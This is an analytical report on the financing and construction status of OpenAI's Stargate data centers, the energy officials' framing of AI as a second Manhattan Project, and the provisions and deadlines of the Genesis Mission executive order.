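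The New Mexico campus, also known as Project Jupiter, is the most likely to be late. It will run on fuel cells that need a steady supply of gas, and in July ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026) relayed a warning from the research firm SemiAnalysis that gas problems could delay it by a year or two. In September Oracle sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party from its obligations when events outside its control prevent it from meeting them. Wheatley's *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (2026) explains that Oracle wanted to be able to delay payments if the campus missed its 2028 date, and was not trying to leave the deal. Oracle insisted that the project was on schedule, which is possible, but a tenant sure of the date would have little reason to send the notice. A delay of a year would push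 more than a fifth of Stargate's planned power past January 2029.

### The lease in southern Ohio

On August 17, 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease with SB Energy for a campus at a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio. The campus is far larger than any of the seven sites and is separate from the small Lordstown site. OpenAI (2026) puts its computing equipment at about 8 GW. The 10 GW figure in headlines is the planned power supply.

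Hardly any of the 10 GW campus will exist by January 2029. The first 0.8 GW should start up in 2028, and construction will continue through 2032, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI will pay only as finished capacity becomes available, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*, so for now the lease is mostly a commitment to rent data centers that have not been built.

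Nvidia carries much of the risk in the meantime. It is guaranteeing credit for the first 4.25 GW and buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy. Nvidia would reportedly cover any loss in value, up to $105 billion, if OpenAI abandoned the lease, no other tenant appeared and SB Energy had to sell. Nvidia will also supply all the chips, so it is in effect backing a customer for its own products.

### Where the money came from

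Whether the partners kept their promise to deploy $100 billion "immediately" depends on what counts as deploying. Epoch's figure of $31.2 billion for Abilene covers only the buildings that are running, and Epoch assigns no cost to a site until part of it works, so spending to date must be considerably higher.

Borrowing is a better guide to what the builders have committed. The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world’s biggest bond fund* reports at least $72 billion of debt that Oracle's partners have taken on for sites in Michigan, Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico. Crusoe had separately secured $15 billion for Abilene, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Biggest Data Center Secures $11.6 Billion in Funding*. If the two sums don't overlap, developers had raised $87 billion before Oracle paid for most of the chips. Commitments have therefore probably passed $100 billion, though this took much longer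 than "immediately" suggests.

The $500 billion is more doubtful, even if every site opens on time. Epoch projects capital costs of $53.0 billion for Shackelford, $66.3 billion for New Mexico and $37.4 billion for Michigan. Adding Abilene brings the total to about $188 billion for 6.8 GW of planned power. At the same rate, all seven sites would cost roughly $265 billion. OpenAI's *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (2025) gave a much larger figure of more than $450 billion over three years for just over 8 GW. The two estimates presumably count different things, perhaps including later replacement of chips. The Ohio campus could make up the difference, since its chips alone may cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but most of that spending would come after the deadline.

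SoftBank was supposed to manage Stargate's finances, but Oracle has taken on much of the cost. In February 2026, Oracle planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year, according to Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026). Over its fiscal year, it spent $23.7 billion more than its business brought in, according to figures in TechRepublic's *Oracle’s AI Data Center Funding Tests OCI Delivery Timelines*. In the next quarter, it spent $28.5 billion on equipment and buildings, more than three times as much as a year earlier.

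On November 20, after raising a further $20 billion by selling debt and shares, Oracle said that it had all the funding it needed to fulfill its OpenAI contract and that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) noted that the company did not specify which reports it meant. The funding includes credit from suppliers and doesn't cover SoftBank's sites. It also doesn't guarantee that OpenAI can pay Oracle over the life of the contract. SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that Altman reportedly told investors in 2024 that he did not expect a profit before 2029.

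Musk said in January 2025 that the investors didn't have the money. They probably didn't have $500 billion at hand, but the construction shows that they could raise a good deal of it from others.

### What the government contributed

Trump had promised emergency declarations, fast approvals and permission for companies to generate power at their own sites. There is no clear evidence that an emergency declaration sped up any of the seven sites. Several do generate their own power, but federal approval cannot guarantee a gas supply, as New Mexico shows. Faster federal permits may have helped in ways that are hard to trace.

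Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centers. The Energy Department cited the order when it chose four of its own properties in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina for AI projects, according to its *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*. None of the seven Stargate sites is on those properties.

The Pike County campus received the clearest federal help. The Department of Energy is leasing part of its former uranium plant to the project. The energy, commerce and interior secretaries attended the announcement on March 20, 2026, five months before OpenAI signed its lease. The campus will also use private land, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing* (2026).

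The government also helped arrange money for the campus, though not from American taxpayers. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* describes $33.3 billion in Japanese funding for 9.2 GW of gas-fired power under Trump's trade agreement with Japan. SB Energy has agreed to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission lines so that local customers don't have to.

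The US Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* lists a $26.5 billion department loan package for utilities in Georgia and Alabama, but neither state has a Stargate site. Trump's January 2025 remark that the government was putting up nothing therefore seems roughly right for direct federal spending on Stargate, unless the department is leasing the Ohio land below market value.

At a White House meeting in March 2026, Trump urged technology companies to pledge to supply the power for their data centers themselves, CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants* reported. In January 2025, he had presented generating power on site as something he would allow the companies to do.

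## Why energy officials called the AI race a second Manhattan Project

Energy Secretary Chris Wright has compared AI to the Manhattan Project since his first month in office. Wright, an engineer who founded and ran the fracking company Liberty Energy, won Senate confirmation on February 3, 2025, two weeks after the Stargate announcement. He usually moved quickly from talking about the bomb to talking about the electricity supply when he made the comparison.

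### Three laboratory visits

On the evening of February 24, 2025, Wright told reporters in Los Alamos, New Mexico, that "AI is the next Manhattan Project," according to Laskey in *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As 'The Next Manhattan Project'*. He was speaking outside the former home of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime project's scientific leader. Wright called the original project a "moonshot," apparently meaning a long shot, that had come together in two and a half years. He said AI was moving incredibly fast, that its impact on defense, economics and science was hard to overstate, and that coming second would be "equally harrowing" for the country.

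The next day Wright was in Albuquerque to visit Sandia National Laboratories. At the city's nuclear museum, he told the press that there was "a second Manhattan Project coming" (Grover, 2025). The Durango Herald reported that he thought leading in AI would take reliable and affordable electricity. The U.S. Department of Energy's official account, *Secretary Wright Emphasizes Importance of AI Leadership, Nuclear Modernization* (2025), includes his call for the country's "brilliant minds" to win the AI race. It also reprints much of a newspaper article in which Wright retold the story of the bomb and then turned to modernizing nuclear weapons and making energy cheaper. The reprinted passages don't mention AI, so he evidently used the wartime history for other purposes too.

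The third visit, on February 28, was to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium for the bomb. Wright attended the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session", where scientists from nine national laboratories spent the day trying advanced AI models on research problems. OpenAI co-hosted the event, and its president, Greg Brockman, appeared with Wright. At a news conference, Wright said that AI was "hitting critical mass" and would "change our world in the next several years", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*.

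"We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," he continued. WUOT's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2* (2025), a local public radio report, says he argued that China had huge resources and was "massively focused" on AI, and that the United States would lose unless it unleashed its innovators, entrepreneurs and construction industry. He wanted to expand electricity production dramatically, "not just for AI" but also to bring manufacturing back.

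*Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025) contains the joint statement from Oak Ridge. In it, Brockman called scientific research one of the most promising uses of AI and said OpenAI wanted to get its technology to the country's top scientists. He did not mention AGI, which his colleague Sam Altman had talked about beside the President five weeks earlier. Wright said in the statement that America would win the AI race, "but first, we must unleash our energy dominance".

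The comparison suits DOE, which traces its origins to the Manhattan Project, as Rigzone's *USA Energy Sec Says We're at the Start of a New Manhattan* noted. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge began as wartime sites, so the department can present the AI race as something its laboratories have done before. It also has relevant equipment, including Frontier, the Oak Ridge supercomputer that in 2022 became the first to perform a billion billion calculations per second.

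Funding may be another reason for the comparison. Senator Bill Hagerty and Representative Chuck Fleischmann toured Oak Ridge with Wright. Both sit on the committees that decide federal spending, and Fleischmann chairs the House panel that covers energy. The comparison may still be sincere, but it also strengthens the laboratory's case for funding.

Before the election, Daniel Poneman noted in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) that people were asking about a Manhattan Project for AI for two reasons. Some wanted to advance the technology, and others wanted to keep its development within limits of "safety and prudence". At the three laboratories, Wright talked only about advancing the technology.

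### The phrase after Oak Ridge

In a video posted on X on May 20, 2025, Wright said "This is Manhattan Project 2" and that the country had to win the AI race as it had won the original. If China got a meaningful lead, he said, "it will be a different world in the future". The quotes come from *Energy secretary ominously brags that AI is Manhattan Project 2*, an article on the left-wing site Daily Kos that criticized the comparison as tasteless, given how many Japanese civilians the bombs killed. DOE's X account also called AI "the next Manhattan Project" and promised in capital letters that the United States would win.

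Wright's best-known version, "The AI race is the second Manhattan project", appeared in a July 15 post. The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reported that Trump announced $92 billion of private investment in data centers and power at an energy and AI summit in Pittsburgh the same day.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright gave his fullest explanation on September 5, in an interview transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With U.S. Secretary of Energy Chris Wright* (2025). The energy historian Daniel Yergin asked what pressure AI would put on the electricity system. "We have to move fast," Wright replied. "I've called AI Manhattan Project 2." He asked the audience to imagine a world in which Germany had built the bomb first. He said that if China got meaningfully ahead in AI, the United States would become "the secondary nation of the planet", and then returned to discussing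 power plants.

Two months later the comparison appeared in Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission. Wright seems to have used the comparison less in 2026. NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century* describes his appearance that year at an AI exposition organized by the policy group SCSP, where he promoted Genesis and warned that a slow, bureaucratic grid would hold AI back. The article does not mention the Manhattan Project.

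By then Wright also had to answer people who did not want data centers near them. Combs (2026), in *US Energy Secretary says 'there's nothing wrong' with data centre critics*, reported that he told an Amazon cloud computing conference he aimed to win opponents' "hearts and minds". At the SCSP event he argued that building data centers and power plants would make electricity cheaper, which may persuade opponents more than talk of a wartime race.

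### What AI would do, and by when

Wright did not mention AGI at the Council on Foreign Relations or in July 2025, when he and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum were interviewed on stage at a Washington AI summit. It does not appear in the published extracts of his interview with Time that autumn either. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Testimony of Secretary Christopher Wright* (2025), he listed leadership in AI among the department's aims, alongside nuclear weapons and the cleanup of Cold War waste.

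Wright's boldest specific claim about AI concerned nuclear fusion, the process that powers stars, which he had studied at university. In September 2025 he told the BBC that AI and the work of American laboratories and companies would reveal several ways to harness fusion within five years. Rowlatt, in *US energy chief tells BBC nuclear fusion will soon power the world*, noted that most scientists think commercial fusion plants are still a long way off. Wright expected fusion power on the grid in eight to 15 years, or between 2033 and 2040. Bloomberg's *Fusion Power Possible in Eight Years, US Energy Chief Says* (2025) gives an earlier deadline for the first step, with the commercial pathway known "during the Trump administration", which ends in January 2029.

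Wright told Time that AI could help scientists understand a tumor's molecular structure and design molecules to stop it growing. Chow reports in *Why Trump's Energy Secretary Wants Data Centers to Cover the U.S.* that Wright hoped many cancers that now kill patients would become manageable within a few years. At the SCSP event, Wright said AI would shorten the studies that power plants and data centers need before they connect to the grid.

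| When Wright spoke | What he said AI would do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | "Change our world" | "The next several years" |
| September 2025 | Help people work out how to harness fusion | Within five years |
| November 2025 | Help make many deadly cancers manageable | "The next few years", as a hope |
| 2026 | Cut grid connection studies from years to weeks or hours | No firm date |

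The Oak Ridge claim is the hardest to check because "changing the world" is a vague standard that smartphones also met. The other claims are specific enough to test eventually, but none clearly requires AGI. For fusion, a program that modeled hot plasma very well and did nothing else might be enough. Wright also gave laboratories and companies part of the credit, so even a breakthrough in 2029 would not show he was right about AI.

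When he talked about AI more generally, he described it as a tool. He told the Council that AI would make businesses more productive and might reduce inequality of ability, because a curious person without much mathematics could have the computer do the math. In 2026 he said that AI "supercharges humans" and "does not replace you". That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's definition of AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Still, an official trying to calm the public might say it regardless of what he privately expected.

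Wright gave AI much greater importance in his remarks about China. If falling behind would make the United States a secondary nation, AI must be able to do something decisive, but he did not say what that was or when it would happen. It could be hacking, weapons design, faster economic growth or all three.

Wright came closest to setting a deadline on the podcast *The AI Race* in November 2025 (Robbins, 2025). According to the transcript in PolitiQuote's *Chris Wright*, he defined success as a "huge lead in AI when I walk out of here", along with faster drug discovery and higher economic growth. This set a target much like Kennedy's date for the Moon landing.

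### From the AI race to power plants

AI is tied to energy policy because AI models run on computers, and a large enough collection of computers uses as much electricity as a city. Burgum told the July summit that people should say "AI factories" instead of "data centers" because these buildings manufacture intelligence all day. Wright told Time that generating intelligence might become the second-highest use of energy, after heat.

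Wright told the Council that the United States already had the companies, technology, scientists and private capital, and that only a failure to build enough electricity generating capacity could stop it from leading. That is a strong claim, since the commission that proposed an AGI program to Congress in 2024 had also worried about chips and cloud computing, and a country with plenty of power could still lose its best researchers.

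Wright had already said that utilities planned to close 100 GW of capacity, about a tenth of the national total, and build 22 GW over the next five years. That would leave the country with 78 GW less. He thought the country needed at least 100 GW more that could run at any hour to stay ahead of China in AI. Even if no plant closed and utilities built everything they had planned, the country would be 78 GW short of his target.

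A hundred gigawatts would power more than 80 campuses the size of Stargate's in Abilene. Wright did not explain how he derived that figure from the goal of staying ahead of China, or link it to any level of AI ability. At Oak Ridge he had said that manufacturing also needed more electricity.

In a race with China, slow permitting starts to look like a security problem if China can build a power plant in the time Americans take to get a permit for one. Burgum said that Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office "in large part" to make sure there was enough power to beat China in AI, according to Wegmann in *Doug Burgum Warns Whoever Wins AI Race 'Controls The World'*. Trump's own remarks at the Stargate announcement fit that account.

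Coal plants were among the first to benefit. The Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order a power plant to keep running in an emergency, and Wright told the Council that he was using emergency powers to stop coal plants from closing. He had also kept open an oil-fired plant that he said was a hundred years old. At the July summit, he argued that a country that needs to add 100 GW should first "stop subtracting" 100 GW.

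The arithmetic is fair, but Wright's explanation for the plant closures is more debatable. He told Time that a significant majority were shutting for political reasons. Chow noted that the government's energy statistics agency had written in 2023 that many coal plants were retiring because they struggled to compete with gas and cheap renewables. Chow added that demand from AI had since changed the calculation, which helps Wright's case for keeping some plants open.

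DOE also offered companies its land. Wright said at the July summit that the department had identified 16 locations for data centers, promised quick permits and help building power plants next to them, and received 300 responses. It then chose the first four. Legal Insurrection's *Trump Cabinet Focused on Powering and Promoting US Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) quotes Wright explaining in April 2025 that private companies would supply the capital, and that in return the government might get lease payments and a share of the computing power for the laboratory on the site.

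Nuclear power is the part of the policy closest to the wartime history. Before Trump's second term, companies had announced plans for an experimental reactor on the site of a wartime uranium plant at Oak Ridge and a new enrichment complex nearby. In July 2025 Wright promised that three advanced reactors at Idaho National Laboratory would be "critical", meaning able to sustain a chain reaction, by the following summer. In 2026 he set July 4 as the date for three small reactors.

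But criticality is only a test, and Wright told the Council in September 2025 that small reactors were probably five or six years from supplying the grid. He thought the industry would need about ten years to stand on its own. Burgum said that nuclear power "doesn't help us in the near term race", that natural gas would win that race, and that the country had to focus on the next 24 months.

Judging by those timetables, both men seem to have expected a long competition in which demand for electricity keeps rising. Someone who thought AGI would settle the contest by 2028 would have little reason to count reactors that connect in 2031 as part of the race. Wright could keep nearly all of his program even if AGI were 30 years away. Burgum's 24 months suggest more hurry, but he was talking about a power shortage and did not say that AI would reach any particular level by July 2027.

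Energy Secretary Chris Wright might have wanted most of this policy even without AI. In *U.S. Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Delivers Remarks at CPAC*, the U.S. Department of Energy's text of a speech to conservative activists, he complained that it is very hard to build anything in America and very easy to stop it. The benefits he offered there were cheaper living and more industry. The AI race gave him a national security argument as well. That argument could still be right, but his urgency is weaker evidence about AI because he already favored the policy on other grounds.

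### Burgum's arms race

Burgum usually calls the contest an "arms race". At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, before Wright took office, he said the country needed more electricity from coal to win it (Brown, McDermott and Dura, *Trump's interior secretary pick Doug Burgum says U.S. needs to make more*, 2025). At a joint briefing with Wright in Milan that September, he called winning the AI arms race one of the principles of US energy policy (Energy Connects, *United States wants to win the AI race with affordable, reliable energy*, 2025).

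Burgum also described the stakes more dramatically than Wright, who said that the world would be different if China led. Washington Examiner's *Losing AI race to China is a bigger threat than global warming* reports that Burgum called defeat by China in the AI race the biggest "existential threat" to the United States. In E&E News' *Burgum*, he says that "what's going to save the planet is winning the AI arms race". He was claiming that the country's survival might be at risk, but he was no more specific than Wright about what AI would be able to do.

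Although Wright uses both terms, the difference in vocabulary may be mostly institutional, since Interior manages federal land and has no bomb laboratories. But "arms race" arguably suits the energy argument better, because an arms race can go on for decades and always needs more power, while the Manhattan Project was over once the bomb worked.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead compared the AI boom to the railroads of the late nineteenth century and the computer boom of the 1990s, according to Speak's *Winning the AI Race Part 4*, an automatic transcript of the July summit. In what he called his perfect world, "which never happens", heavy spending on AI would give way to a productivity boom in 2026. His comparison presents AI as a source of growth and doesn't depend on having an enemy.

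### A wartime project without a general

General Groves ran the Manhattan Project in secret with public money, and the government owned the result. Wright wants almost the opposite for AI. In a March 2025 speech quoted by Daily Kos, he called AI "an energy-intensive manufacturing industry" and said "we" needed to "get out of the way". At the July summit, he said that he and Burgum were there only to remove roadblocks so that capitalism, consumers and investors could decide what to build.

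Wright reasoned that nobody would have built an atomic bomb privately in 1942, but that by 2025 private companies already had the money, scientists and technology for AI. The government therefore only had to deal with the obstacles that companies could not remove themselves. At Oak Ridge he said it should help industry "run fast and hard". On this view, the second Manhattan Project resembles the first in its speed and in having a rival, while the government provides land, laboratories and permits.

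This partly follows precedent, because companies did much of the wartime work. Poneman describes the original project as a public-private partnership under federal supervision. Wright's approach is also a partnership, but with far less federal supervision.

Wright also wants the companies to pay. In September 2025 he said that data center developers should provide their own electricity where the grid is short of power, according to Axios' *Data centers should be ready to bring their own power, Wright says* (2025). He later told Time that a company needing a gigawatt should bring more than a gigawatt of new capacity. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI were among the first to sign a pledge on power costs in March 2026. Wilkinson quotes Trevor Higgins of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, who called the pledge "vague and largely meaningless" because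 it was voluntary and guaranteed customers nothing.

In a television clip transcribed by Grabien, Wright says that local communities also decide whether to accept a data center and that nobody wants to impose one on them. He adds that a project Americans block will go up somewhere else, perhaps in China or the Middle East. He uses the AI race to persuade residents but does not propose to overrule them.

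Wright has been less willing to stay out of decisions about power plants. An order to keep a coal plant open overrides its planned closure, and the administration has also stopped projects. He openly accepts one exception, for nuclear power. In July he said that "even a free market guy like me" thinks it needs some help to get started, because the government had "smothered" the industry for three decades.

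Six weeks after saying that he wasn't there to tell anyone what to build, Wright defended a stop-work order on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm near Rhode Island that was 80 percent complete. An audience member at the Council asked why the administration would halt projects in which companies had already invested billions. Wright called the question "totally legitimate" and said officials needed to find out whether the permits had properly protected whales, fisheries and coastlines. He had already criticized the quick approval of wind farms to Yergin, saying that when people rush "because we're in a crisis and it must happen, bad things happen".

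## What the Genesis Mission order says and requires

Trump signed Executive Order 14363 on November 24, 2025. It draws on the Manhattan Project comparison that Wright had been making for exactly nine months, when he called AI the next Manhattan Project. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order's five-page text in the Federal Register, tells the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into a single AI system for research. The department had about nine months to try to demonstrate a working first version.

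### What the comparison covers

Trump begins the order by describing "a race for global technology dominance" in AI. He cites his AI Action Plan, a list of policies from July 2025, as recognizing that the country should invest in AI-enabled science. He then says "the challenges we face" require a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which he says helped win the war and give rise to DOE.

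So the order applies the comparison both to a race to develop AI and to the use of AI in science. A country could do well at one and badly at the other. The rest of the order is almost entirely about science. Trump promises "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", but he doesn't order anyone to build a more capable general-purpose model.

In the order, Trump also compares the mission to the Manhattan Project only in urgency and ambition, not in size, cost or secrecy. The order describes a race but does not name an opponent or mention China. One clause tells the President's science adviser to look for opportunities to work with other countries.

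A search of the order for "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" finds none of them.

### The platform, part by part

The order's centerpiece is the American Science and Security Platform. Most of the platform's parts existed before the order, in different places under different managers, and the main new idea is to connect them.

The platform first needs data. Trump describes the federal government's scientific datasets as the world's largest collection of its kind, and he wants the platform to also include company data, open data and synthetic data from DOE's own simulations. Combining these sources may be the hardest part. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*, an early analysis from a Washington think tank, notes that DOE's laboratories run on different networks, and that universities usually keep the data their researchers collect at DOE facilities. Sharing the data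 requires legal agreements and trust, which a president can't create by order.

DOE was operating the three most powerful publicly benchmarked supercomputers in the world when Darío Gil, its under secretary for science, testified to Congress that December. But two months later he told staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory that there was a "massive" gap between the computing power that scientists could use and what the laboratories had (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). The order also allows for cloud computing and company-owned machines.

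A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT learned mostly from text, whereas a scientific foundation model might learn from crystal structures or particle collisions. Brookhaven researchers showed Gil a model for nuclear and particle physics that drew on 300 petabytes of data from the laboratory's collider.

Under the order, AI agents on the platform are to explore "design spaces" (all the possible versions of a thing), evaluate experimental results, and automate workflows. Robotic laboratories then do the physical work. CSIS cites a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, more than a typical doctoral student runs in four years.

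To see how the parts should fit together, suppose a chemist wants a strong magnet made only from common elements. The example is realistic, since Gil told Congress that DOE already had AI projects looking for more abundant substitutes for critical materials. The chemist specifies the properties the magnet needs, and a foundation model trained on known materials proposes thousands of candidates and predicts their properties. An agent picks the best few hundred, books time on a supercomputer, simulates them in more detail and discards those that look unstable. It sends perhaps twenty recipes to a robotic laboratory, which makes and measures samples. The results, including the failures, are added to the dataset, which should improve the model's guesses in the next round.

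Officials call this a closed loop. Gil said parts of it worked by December 2025, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*. A scientist could pose a question, and the software would reserve supercomputer time, analyze the output and start an experiment.

The loop can fail at several points. A model may propose a material that nobody can make, or the existing data may be too thin to learn from. Gil said at Brookhaven that some problems lack suitable datasets and others need AI methods more advanced than any available yet. He thought the best candidates were problems where a model keeps improving as it grows and gets more data. Even a successful loop produces only a small laboratory sample. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* describes the gap between a discovery and a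 commercially viable product as the biggest challenge in industrial manufacturing. The order tries to cover this later stage through the production tools that the platform is supposed to include.

### The deadlines

Trump set seven deadlines. Six fall to the Energy Secretary and one to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios.

| Time allowed | Date | Who must act | What the order requires |
|---|---|---|---|
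| 60 days | January 23, 2026 | Energy Secretary | Submit a list of at least 20 science and technology challenges |
| 30 days after the list arrives | February 22, 2026, if it arrived on the last day | Science adviser | Review the list and coordinate a longer one with other agencies |
| 90 days | February 22, 2026 | Energy Secretary | Identify the computing, storage and networks available |
| 120 days | March 24, 2026 | Energy Secretary | Identify the first data and models, and plan how to add outside datasets |
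| 240 days | July 22, 2026 | Energy Secretary | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 270 days | August 21, 2026 | Energy Secretary | Seek to demonstrate an "initial operating capability" for at least one challenge |
| One year | November 24, 2026 | Energy Secretary | Send the President a first report, then one every year |

The Secretary must also update the list of challenges annually. The list must cover six fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors.

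Most of these tasks produce a list, a plan or a review. By July, officials must find out what robotic laboratories the government has, but the order sets no deadline for building one. The only deadline for getting something to work is August 21. By then the Secretary must "seek to demonstrate" the platform if money is available, so an unsuccessful attempt would still comply. The annual report must describe any "measurable scientific advances", but the order doesn't require the program to make any.

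### Money, security and companies

The order provides no money, because only Congress can do that. Trump makes six of the instructions, and the order as a whole, subject to available appropriations. The only cost he explicitly assigns is that of publishing the order, which DOE has to pay. CSIS concluded that DOE would have to reorganize its existing resources, and that some research programs would lose money or computer time as a result. Congress had put some money into AI for science in the July 2025 budget law, before the mission existed.

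The security provisions are mostly about theft and leaks. The Secretary must follow rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity, vet everyone who asks to use the platform, and impose "uniform and stringent" controls on outsiders' access to data and models. CSIS worried that a model trained on sensitive federal data could reveal information with military uses, and found no framework in the order for weighing that risk against openness. The order also does not specify what should happen if an agent running experiments by itself does something dangerous.

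Companies can take part through cooperative research agreements, partnerships at DOE facilities or "other appropriate arrangements". The Secretary must write standard agreements for sharing data and models, and rules on who owns inventions from AI-directed experiments. The order sets no deadline for either, so DOE could start working with companies before settling these terms.

The order names no companies, but DOE's list of collaborators included Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*, which noted that their exact contributions were unknown. Briefly's *Trump's AI 'Genesis Mission'*, an extract from a Nature news article, says companies are likely to get unprecedented access to federal scientific data. Whether this exchange is good for the public depends on what the companies give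 in return, which the order leaves to the agreements with them.

### What the order claims about AI

Of the three questions about abilities, timing and action, Trump answers the one about action in great detail. He specifies who should build the platform, what it should contain and when each administrative step is due.

Trump's claims about what AI can do vary in strength. The agents he describes for automating laboratory work already partly existed. He also says the mission as a whole "can solve the most challenging problems of this century", which would be extraordinary if it happened. But he credits that to a national effort of scientists, universities and companies using AI, and he doesn't claim that AI could do it alone or match a human scientist.

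The order sets no date by which AI should reach any particular capability. Its deadlines are all for officials, and they could remain unchanged even if AGI were 30 years away. The main reason it gives for hurrying is rivalry, though the phrase "the revolution underway in computing" also hints that major change is imminent.

The order does not mention AGI, but that is only weak evidence about what its drafters expected. An executive order instructs agencies, and a forecast would have no legal function in it, so the drafters might have left AGI out even if they thought it was two years away. The text does show that the program can be justified without believing in AGI.

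### Doubling research productivity in a decade

The mission's best-known goal, to double "the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", is also missing from the order. It comes from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), a press release issued the same day. In the order, Trump promises to "multiply the return on taxpayer investment" in research, without saying by how much. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025), is more cautious than the press release, with the aim to "dramatically expand" the productivity of federal research within a decade.

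Doubling in ten years takes growth of about 7.2 percent a year. In *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community*, Gil (2025) set a faster pace for the national laboratories, which are supposed to double their productivity in five years. That takes growth of about 15 percent a year. Counting from the launch, the laboratories would have until November 2030 and the country until November 2035, both well after Trump's term ends.

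The goal requires research productivity to grow by 7 percent a year, but it seems to have been falling. According to the fact sheet, scientific progress has stalled since the 1990s even though budgets soared, and it now takes more researchers to get the same results. CSIS agrees that there is a worldwide slowdown but says the cause is unclear. Perhaps earlier scientists made the easy discoveries, or universities push researchers into overly narrow specialties. If productivity would otherwise fall by 3 percent a year, AI would have to raise it by more than 10 percent a year to meet the goal.

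Doubling research productivity is hard to measure because there is no agreed unit for research output. Productivity is output divided by input, and the input is the roughly $1 trillion a year that the United States spends on research and development. Counting papers would be a poor measure of output when AI can write them. At a hearing in June 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, asked Wright how DOE would measure the doubling. Wright suggested the speed of drug discovery, or getting the equivalent of $2 trillion of research for $1 trillion, according to Zhang (2026), in *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing*. The second suggestion only restates the goal in dollars. The first could work for one field, although a drug discovered twice as fast still has to go through clinical trials.

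At a hearing on December 10, 2025, Gil had listed other measures: computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and whether scientists were adopting them (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). These would show whether DOE had built the platform and whether scientists used it, but not whether it helped them discover more. A better test would compare similar projects with and without the platform.

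DOE may also not deserve much of the credit if the country meets the goal. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) quotes Gil as applying the goal to the country's whole "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", and he says the private sector carries out about two-thirds of that R&D. If drug companies doubled their productivity with AI they had bought themselves, the country could reach the target with little help from DOE.

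### How officials presented the order

The order mentions only the Manhattan Project, but the White House preferred the Apollo comparison in public. The launch announcement, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (White House, 2025), describes the mission as "inspired by the legacy of the Apollo Program". Kratsios told reporters that it was the largest marshaling of federal scientific resources since Apollo. He may have been referring to the laboratories and their roughly 40,000 staff, since there was no new budget. Wright mentioned both programs in his statement and said that the country was again calling on its "brightest minds and industries".

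Apollo is probably a better comparison for the mission in one respect, because it was civilian and public. But anyone with a television could check whether Kennedy's goal had been met.

Kratsios made the launch's boldest claim about AI's capabilities when he said that it would automate experiment design and speed up simulations, cutting discovery times "from years to days or even hours". Washington Examiner's *Trump’s moonshot* also quotes him as promising "autonomous, closed-loop experimentation". The fact sheet from the same day says that research that once took years "could now take weeks or months". Cutting a year to a month is a twelvefold speedup, and cutting it to an hour is almost 9,000-fold.

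Gil, who had run IBM's research division before Wright put him in charge of the mission, wrote the most urgently of the three. In a November 28 letter, he told DOE and laboratory staff that "the one thing we don't have is time" and that they should act as if their lives depended on the work, "because they do". He cited the pace of progress in computing and competition from China. He also argued, much as Wright had, that Genesis would need partners, unlike the wartime project, because companies were already building AI supercomputers that cost tens of billions of dollars each.

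Gil (2025), in *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil*, called the mission "our generation's" version of a Manhattan- or Apollo-scale project. He told the committee that AI models were already 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times faster than traditional systems, and that if an adversary adopted them first, "they'll be 1,000x better".

These numbers are compatible with a goal of only doubling productivity in ten years. Suppose simulation takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it 1,000 times faster. The other half, which might be spent building samples or waiting for equipment, takes as long as before, so the whole project goes only about twice as fast. Gil's warning about a rival that is 1,000 times better therefore doesn't follow from his examples unless AI and robots speed up nearly every step.

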